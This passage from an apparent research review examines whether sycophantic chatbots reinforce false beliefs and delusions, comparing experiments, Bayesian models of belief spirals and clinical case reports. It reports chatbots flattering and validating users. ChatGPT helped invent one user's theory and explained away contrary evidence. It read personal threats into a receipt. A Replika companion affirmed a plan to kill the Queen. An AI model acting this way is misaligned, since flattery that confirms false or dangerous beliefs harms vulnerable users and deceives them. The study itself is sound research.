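Much of the conflict arises because the studies compared agreeable chatbots with different alternatives. Conlon and Schwardmann compared a chat with no chat, and Rathje and colleagues included a group that talked about pets. In both studies, an ordinary chatbot did not make people's positions more extreme. The larger effects come from comparisons with a chatbot that criticized the user or with unbiased examples. An agreeable chatbot can therefore leave people much worse off than a good adviser would, even if they end up no worse off than with no adviser.

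Another difference is whether the chatbot's arguments are new to the user. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people tend to overlook considerations against their own leaning, so these carry more weight when the chatbot mentions them. A chatbot could therefore mostly agree with someone and still moderate his view. For illustration, suppose it mentions eight considerations, and the user has already thought of four of those that support him. If five of the eight support him, he hears one new argument for his view and three against it. If six support him, he hears two new arguments on each side. If each new argument carries equal weight, his view would moderate with five supporting considerations and stay the same with six, as in the experiment.

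This protection depends on the chatbot having new arguments against the user's view. It can explain the other side of an investment decision because it has the whole problem. In a quarrel, it has only the user's account, and Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's perspective. When a user believes that an agency is watching him, the chatbot likewise has only his account of what he has seen. In Brooks's conversation, many of the new arguments supported his theory, because ChatGPT was helping to invent it.

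The stakes also differ. Many of the economists' tasks paid a bonus for a good answer, and few people care deeply whether they are right about a tax calculation. People's views on abortion, or on who was to blame in a quarrel, are tied to how they see themselves, and they rarely lose money by being wrong. This might make people more willing to accept flattery, but such views are also harder to shift in either direction, which may be why the political effects were only a few points.

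Finally, the studies measure different outcomes. A person can choose a more moderate investment without changing their opinion of the stock market, or feel more certain of an opinion without acting on it. The studies also measure sycophancy differently. Conlon and Schwardmann found that their ordinary chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average of 54 other models, while Cheng and colleagues matched theirs to leading products. Both comparisons can be right because Conlon and Schwardmann counted arguments, while Cheng's team counted endorsements of what the user had done.

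### Does the effect grow with repetition?

In a delusional spiral, the same belief grows over many rounds, and these experiments barely test that. Batista and Griffiths' participants saw only two examples from the chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants had six or seven chats, but each was about a new decision, and there was no sign that the effect changed over the session. Cheng and colleagues found a smaller effect after eight turns about a real quarrel than after one reply about an imaginary one, though the different kinds of quarrel make the results hard to compare.

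Better evidence of growth comes from experiments with an algorithm that was not a chatbot. *How human-AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot, 2025), cited by Cheng and colleagues, had people make simple judgments, such as whether a set of faces looked more happy or sad. An algorithm trained on their answers exaggerated their slight bias. New participants who repeatedly saw the algorithm's answers became more biased themselves, often without realizing how much it had influenced them. The algorithm learned from an earlier group and did not adapt to the person using it, so the experiments are closer to training a chatbot on users' ratings than to a single conversation.

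Experiments with chatbots can last for weeks. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues report five studies with 3,075 people, one of which followed a representative sample of Americans for three weeks. They found that sycophantic AI changed how people approach their closest relationships. They studied relationships rather than confidence in a false claim, but a similar study could track a belief.

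### Which side moves more?

Most of these experiments measure only the person. Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025) measured both the person and the chatbot in *Beyond One-Way Influence*. They recruited 266 people and assigned each person one of 50 controversial topics, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS. Two groups debated their topics for at least ten minutes with GPT-4o, which had instructions to argue against them. In one of these groups, the chatbot also had personal information about each participant, such as their age, occupation and opinions. A control group read a fixed statement of the opposing view.

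The researchers rated opinions on a five-point scale before and after, and counted the size of each change regardless of its direction.

| Group | Average change in the person | Average change in the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed statement | 0.75 | 0 |
| Standard chatbot | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| Chatbot with personal information | 0.93 | 1.48 |

The chatbot changed its position more than the person did, usually toward the person's view. In 133 of the 166 debates, the gap between their positions narrowed without the two switching sides, and in 89 of those 133 the chatbot moved more than the person. Personal stories were the kind of message most likely to precede a change in either participant's position.

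The figures for people probably overstate the chatbot's influence. Someone who wavers at random between two neighboring ratings will show a positive change on this measure, and people who only read a statement changed almost as much as those who debated. The figures for the chatbot are also hard to interpret, because it began with an assigned position, often a strong one, from which it could mostly move only toward the user. Its instructions might also have had less effect as the conversation went on, regardless of what the user said. To measure the user's influence alone, a researcher would need to compare these debates with equally long conversations in which the user doesn't argue back.

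The result is still consistent with the chat logs in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, where a delusional message had a larger immediate effect when it came from the user than from the chatbot. It also suggests how a spiral could start with a chatbot that disagrees. If the chatbot gives in before the user does, he may find its agreement more convincing than if it had agreed from the start. The experiment ended too early to show whether that happens.

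Jiang and colleagues measured GPT-4o's final position by asking it for a rating, which may differ from the position the user saw it take. In a later study, *To Manipulate or Not* (Siahkamari, Nguyen and MacNeil, 2026), pairs of language models held 480 debates on the causes of climate change, each 20 rounds long. The researchers recorded the position each model reported when asked separately, and whether it accepted or rejected the other's arguments during the debate. The two measures gave the same value in only about a third of turns.

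Whether the debaters' positions moved closer together also depended on the models. The gap shrank by 1.26 points on a seven-point scale when both were GPT-6 Luna, but grew by 0.70 to 0.83 points when one was GPT-6 Luna and the other was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Other chatbots may therefore not shift toward people's views as readily as GPT-4o did.

### What could an ethical experiment still test?

The experiments are much shorter than a delusional spiral. The chats Conlon and Schwardmann studied averaged about nine messages, while the logs Moore and colleagues studied averaged about 20,000 messages and 250 conversations per person.

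The beliefs in these experiments also differ from clinical delusions. Many people hold odd beliefs without being ill, and *The Dynamics of Delusion* notes that how clinically serious a delusion is depends on how much it preoccupies a person, how firmly they hold it and how much distress it causes. The experiments measure how firmly participants believe in a hidden rule, but not how much it preoccupies them.

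These experiments also report averages from the general population, and spirals may be rare. If 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, as OpenAI estimates, an experiment with 1,510 people would include about one of them. An ordinary chatbot could moderate most people's views and still seriously harm a few, and none of these studies would detect the harm.

Researchers already change false beliefs in controlled experiments, though nobody should try to give people delusions. In the four studies of *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a chatbot argued either for it or against it. Afterwards the researchers told participants whether the chatbot had deceived them, and a second conversation with the AI corrected every false claim. The first chatbot argued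 for a fixed position, so the studies test persuasion rather than a feedback loop. The same safeguards would suit an experiment on sycophancy.

Such an experiment could isolate the effect of the feedback loop. Participants would discuss a harmless question with a known answer, such as whether an old invention worked, in short sessions over two or three weeks, and rate their confidence after every reply. In one group, the chatbot would choose evidence to suit what each participant had just said. Each participant in a second group would receive the evidence chosen for a randomly assigned partner in the first. Both groups would see the same amount of slanted evidence, but it would follow the participant's own belief only in the first group. If the feedback matters, people who start with opposite leanings should move further apart in the first group than in the second, and this difference between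 the groups should grow from session to session.

An ethical trial in people at risk of psychosis could only change the chatbot to make it safer. Researchers could recruit patients who already use one, give some of them a less agreeable version alongside their usual care, and track how firmly all the patients hold their beliefs and how much time they spend on those beliefs. If the chatbot's agreement helps sustain a delusion, conviction should fall faster in the group with the less agreeable version than in the others. The trial would also have to record whether patients went back to a more agreeable chatbot.

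## What do these models leave out?

Most of the models describe a person by one number, their confidence in a claim. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that this is narrow, since people in a spiral may also spend excessive time with the chatbot and withdraw from others. *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction* (Yao, 2026) treats the simulated spirals as a lower limit on what happens to real people, who also bring emotions and social needs to the chat. But the missing factors can also protect people. Participants in Batista and Griffiths' number puzzle changed their confidence far less than a naive Bayesian would have.

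### A change in what feels real

Nielsen and Osler (2026), in *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, object to treating delusions as confident false beliefs. Drawing on phenomenology, the branch of philosophy that studies the structure of experience, they argue that a person with psychosis loses the sense of living in a world shared with others, which is more basic than accuracy. Other people normally sustain that sense because they see things from their own position and sometimes disagree. A chatbot has no position of its own, yet it can feel like another person who confirms what the user sees. The user may then gradually come to experience a private version of the world as ordinary, a process Nielsen and Osler call existential drift.

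In epistemic drift, a person loses confidence in shared knowledge. A modeler can represent this by lowering the weight the user gives to sources other than the chatbot. Existential drift is harder to represent because it changes what seems real or worth questioning in the first place, and it needn't involve any delusional belief. The user might feel a tension between the chatbot's world and the one around him, or he might feel nothing because the chatbot's company hides the loneliness that would otherwise be a warning sign.

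Brooks's case supports both views. When he began checking the street through his curtains, his surroundings had apparently taken on a new meaning, which a confidence rating would not record. But his quick recovery would be surprising if his whole sense of reality had changed. Nielsen and Osler describe psychosis as a state in which the person can no longer see the matter as others would. They also suggest that many reported cases resemble acute and transient psychotic disorder, in which delusions begin suddenly, last for days or weeks, and resolve well.

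The models can be right about confidence even if something deeper also changes, so this objection limits their scope without refuting them. Nielsen and Osler call their account of how the drift occurs speculative. Interviews could test their account. If existential drift comes first, people should remember ordinary life seeming strange or irrelevant before they became convinced of anything in particular. *A new predictive coding model for a more comprehensive account of delusions* (Harding, Wolpe and colleagues, 2024) offers a possible reply from within predictive processing, but a modeler would still have to connect its theory to conversation.

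### Agreement from a companion

In December 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail went to Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had spent weeks discussing the plan with "Sarai", his companion on the chatbot app Replika, which assured him that he was "well trained". The reply gave him no information about the castle or his chances. In *Hallucinating with AI*, Osler (2025) argues that a chatbot in such a case is a tool for thinking, like a notebook, but also seems to be another person, whose agreement can make an idea feel real. She calls the result a distributed delusion, one that develops across the person and the machine instead of passing from one to the other.

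The coupled models treat the pair as one system, so they can accommodate much of Osler's account. They differ from it mainly over why agreement matters. A user who learns that the chatbot would have agreed anyway should stop responding to its agreement if that agreement works as evidence, but may keep responding if it works as companionship. In the warning-label experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, trust fell but influence did not detectably change, which slightly favors the companionship explanation.

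A modeler can represent companionship as an extra push toward whatever the user says. The math is then the same as in the earlier case of a user who counts his own repeated words as evidence, so the push can create a tipping belief even when all the studies are honestly chosen. The model still leaves out what the user might lose by changing his mind, such as the companion's approval.

*Derationalizing Delusions* (Bell, Raihani and Wilkinson, 2020) argues more broadly against explaining delusions by faulty reasoning. People with delusions usually reason normally about other subjects. Healthy people can also acquire equally strange beliefs through ordinary social influence, as when whole communities feared a "phantom anaesthetist" who gassed people. And most delusions are about other people, with themes such as persecution, status or love. Bell and colleagues therefore propose that delusions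 involve a disturbance of coalitional cognition, the mental processes by which people form alliances, win support and judge their standing in a group.

Williams and Montagnese, in *Bayesian Psychiatry and the Social Focus of Delusions*, raise a related problem for predictive processing. If the brain gave all prediction errors the wrong precision, people should develop odd beliefs about all kinds of subjects, so the theory doesn't explain why persecution is the most common theme of delusions. They propose keeping the Bayesian mathematics and adding what is known about the brain's specialized systems, including those for social life. The conversation models avoid this problem only because the modeler supplies the false claim in advance.

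According to Bell and colleagues, socially spread beliefs fade when the community loses interest, whereas clinical delusions respond less to social context. Brooks's quick recovery fits the first description. But the social account also implies that a chatbot should have little effect on people with clinical delusions, since they respond less to others. Yet in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, the Vanderbilt study of medical records, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) judged that chatbots had amplified existing symptoms in most of the affected patients. The two findings are compatible if a person with a delusion resists disagreement but still welcomes support. A model would then need separate weights for disagreement and support, and possibly for each source.

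### Mood, sleep and isolation

If mania drives both heavy chatbot use and delusions, the two will be strongly associated even if the chatbot contributes nothing. As an invented example, suppose 1% of people are becoming manic, half of them use chatbots heavily, and 20% of them develop delusions regardless of how much they use chatbots. Among everyone else, 2% are heavy users and 0.1% develop delusions, again regardless of use. Delusions would then affect about 4.1% of heavy users and 0.2% of other people, a twentyfold difference.

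The published cases contain many causes that these models leave out. The man Shah and Morrin treated had slept about five hours over six nights after taking several drugs. ChatGPT advised him to sleep, but when he reported insomnia it also told him, "You're just glowing from the inside out." He improved after his doctors restricted his use of ChatGPT, but they had also given him an antipsychotic and helped him sleep.

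*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman who was taking a prescribed stimulant and had a "36-hour sleep deficit" when she first used ChatGPT. She then stayed up another night asking it to help her reach her dead brother, so her sleep loss both preceded the chat and resulted from it. Her delusions returned three months later, after she had slept little while traveling. She had also stopped her antipsychotic, resumed the stimulant and gone back to ChatGPT, but this time the delusions arose largely without its encouragement. The second episode is therefore better evidence for sleep loss and medication as causes than for sycophancy.

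*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) reports a case in which the timing is less clear. A 13-year-old girl came to hospital with delusions and hallucinations after a week of total insomnia. She also had a low-grade fever and fluctuating confusion, which can be signs of a physical illness affecting the brain. But her thousands of messages with a chatbot went back three months, and some of its replies had suggested that she had supernatural powers.

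Larger samples don't separate these causes either. Of the 28 patients in the Vanderbilt study, 25 had previously taken psychiatric medication and 16 had been in a psychiatric hospital before. Seven had bipolar disorder with psychotic features. Only one had been diagnosed with drug-induced psychosis, so drugs are unlikely to explain most of the cases. Bergson and colleagues found no significant difference in psychiatric history between these patients and 17 who used chatbots for everyday purposes, but groups this small could miss a large difference. *New research*, from Aarhus University in Denmark, reports 38 patients whose chatbot use seemed to have worsened their mental illness. Their most common problems included delusions, suicidal thoughts and eating disorders, so a model of false belief would cover only some of them.

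Researchers can't solve the problem by comparing people who slept equally badly. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* lists disrupted sleep among the harms of chatbot use that may come before a crisis. If chatbot use causes sleep loss and sleep loss causes delusions, this comparison would leave out part of the chatbot's effect. A study would need to record sleep, mood and chatbot use every day to see which changes first, and preferably assign some users to a chatbot that ends conversations at night.

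Isolation is easier to add to the models. Suppose that for each reply, a naive user also receives *m* equally strong pieces of honest evidence from elsewhere, such as a friend who has read about the herbal remedy. With Chandra and colleagues' other settings, the tipping belief becomes:

tipping belief = 0.4 + 0.1 × (1 + m)/π

At an agreement rate of 0.5, the tipping belief is 60% for a user who hears only the chatbot and 80% for one who hears one piece of outside evidence per reply. With two pieces per reply, there is no tipping belief below certainty. A man who is 70% sure of the falsehood and still talks to his friend therefore tends to drift back toward the truth. If he stops seeing his friend, he tends to drift further into the falsehood, although neither his belief nor the chatbot has changed. If the belief itself makes him withdraw from his friend, it creates a second feedback loop.

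These other causes do not defeat the models, but they limit what a case report can show about the loop.

### How the story grows

Brooks became surer of a remark about pi, then came to believe in a threat to encryption, and then in surveillance. Chandra and colleagues' model has one yes-or-no claim, and Ghosh and colleagues' has two opposing opinions, so neither can show how one idea leads to the next.

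Augustin and colleagues try to describe this growth with what they call the amplification spiral. They propose that sycophancy combines with two other features of chatbots to produce it:

- Linguistic alignment is the copying of the user's vocabulary and sentence structure.
- Hyperpersonalized generation is the creation of new material from his own ideas, history and concerns.

In one case they cite, a man asked ChatGPT to examine a receipt for Chinese food for hidden messages. The chatbot agreed that the receipt needed analysis, then claimed to find references to his mother, his former girlfriend, intelligence agencies and a demonic symbol. Sycophancy could explain why it accepted his suspicion, but not why the reply included his mother. That detail came from his life and gave him a new suspicion to discuss.

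Researchers have found evidence for each feature separately. In 1,319 conversations that Augustin and colleagues cite, GPT-4o adjusted its language mainly after the user's first message, while users moved toward the chatbot's style more gradually. But nobody has shown that closer alignment in language makes delusions more likely, or that the three features together do more harm than sycophancy alone. Augustin and colleagues present the spiral as a hypothesis about a process and say it doesn't explain why only a minority of users are affected.

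A Bayesian model can represent a growing story by adding claims. Suppose a man thinks that if his discovery is real, there is a 30% chance he is under surveillance, and if it isn't, there is a 0.1% chance. When he is 1% sure of the discovery, he should put the chance of surveillance at 0.4%. When he is 99% sure, he should put it at almost 30%, even though he has seen no evidence of surveillance.

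New claims can also protect old ones from contrary evidence. Suppose a user is 90% sure he has made a discovery and writes to several agencies, which don't answer. If silence is 90% likely when a discovery is worthless and 30% likely when it is real, his confidence should fall to 75%. But ChatGPT told Brooks that the silence reflected the seriousness of his findings. A user who accepts this may expect agencies to be just as silent about a real discovery as about a worthless one, so he stays at 90%. He would seem to an observer to be ignoring contrary evidence, as if his disconfirmation weight were zero, although he has applied Bayes' rule correctly to a bad explanation.

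Adding more claims to the model therefore answers part of the objection. But the modeler has to list them in advance, whereas a user and a chatbot invent them as they go. Simulations in which a language model plays the user can produce new claims, but the modeler then no longer knows exactly how that user updates. The simple models remain useful for explaining how confidence in a given idea grows, but they can't predict which idea the user and chatbot will come up with next.

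### When different causes produce the same belief

With enough adjustable weights, a Bayesian model can fit almost any change of belief. A good fit therefore doesn't reveal why a particular person became certain. To see the problem, let a user's trust be the share of a result's usual weight that he gives it when it comes from the chatbot. Each supporting reply of the usual strength then has this effect:

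change in log-odds = evidence weight × trust × 0.41

Only the product of evidence weight and trust affects the result. The next table compares two users who both start at 50%. One weighs evidence normally and trusts the chatbot fully, while the other overreacts to all evidence but only half trusts the chatbot.

| What the user learns | Weight 1, trust 1 | Weight 2, trust 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 supporting reply | 60% | 60% |
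| 5 supporting replies | 88% | 88% |
| 10 supporting replies | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| 1 equally strong result that he sees for himself | 60% | 69% |

Researchers could not distinguish a user who overreacts only to the chatbot from one who overreacts to all evidence by observing how they respond to its replies, no matter how many replies there were or whether they supported the claim or opposed it. If the researchers could measure the users' beliefs accurately, they could distinguish them by showing both a single result from outside the chat. The two users also need different help. A less agreeable chatbot would protect both, but the second user would still overreact to a newspaper or a friend.

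A changed prior can look like a changed evidence weight if researchers start measuring the user's belief late. Suppose a user is 95% sure of a claim after five supporting replies. He could have started at 50% and given each reply about 1.45 times its proper weight, or started at 71% and weighed the replies correctly. One more supporting reply would take him to 97.2% in the first case and 96.6% in the second, a difference too small for most rating scales to detect.

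A rising belief alone isn't enough to identify its cause, but this doesn't affect the finding that certain settings are enough to cause a spiral. *A Bayesian perspective on delusions* argues that researchers must measure a patient's confidence in his belief separately from his confidence in new information. For a chatbot user, they would also have to separate his trust in the chatbot from his general response to evidence. They could ask for his belief before the first reply to get his prior, show him a result directly to see how he weighs evidence, and later have the chatbot report an equally strong result. Comparing the two shifts in his belief would measure his trust in the chatbot.

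Researchers would need to repeat these measurements during the conversation, because the user's trust may grow as the chatbot becomes familiar. They should also test him with both supporting and opposing results, on the subject of his belief and on a neutral one, since he might overreact only to evidence about himself. Small bets could help check his stated percentages, because someone who says "95%" but bets as if he were 80% sure would otherwise seem to give evidence too much weight.
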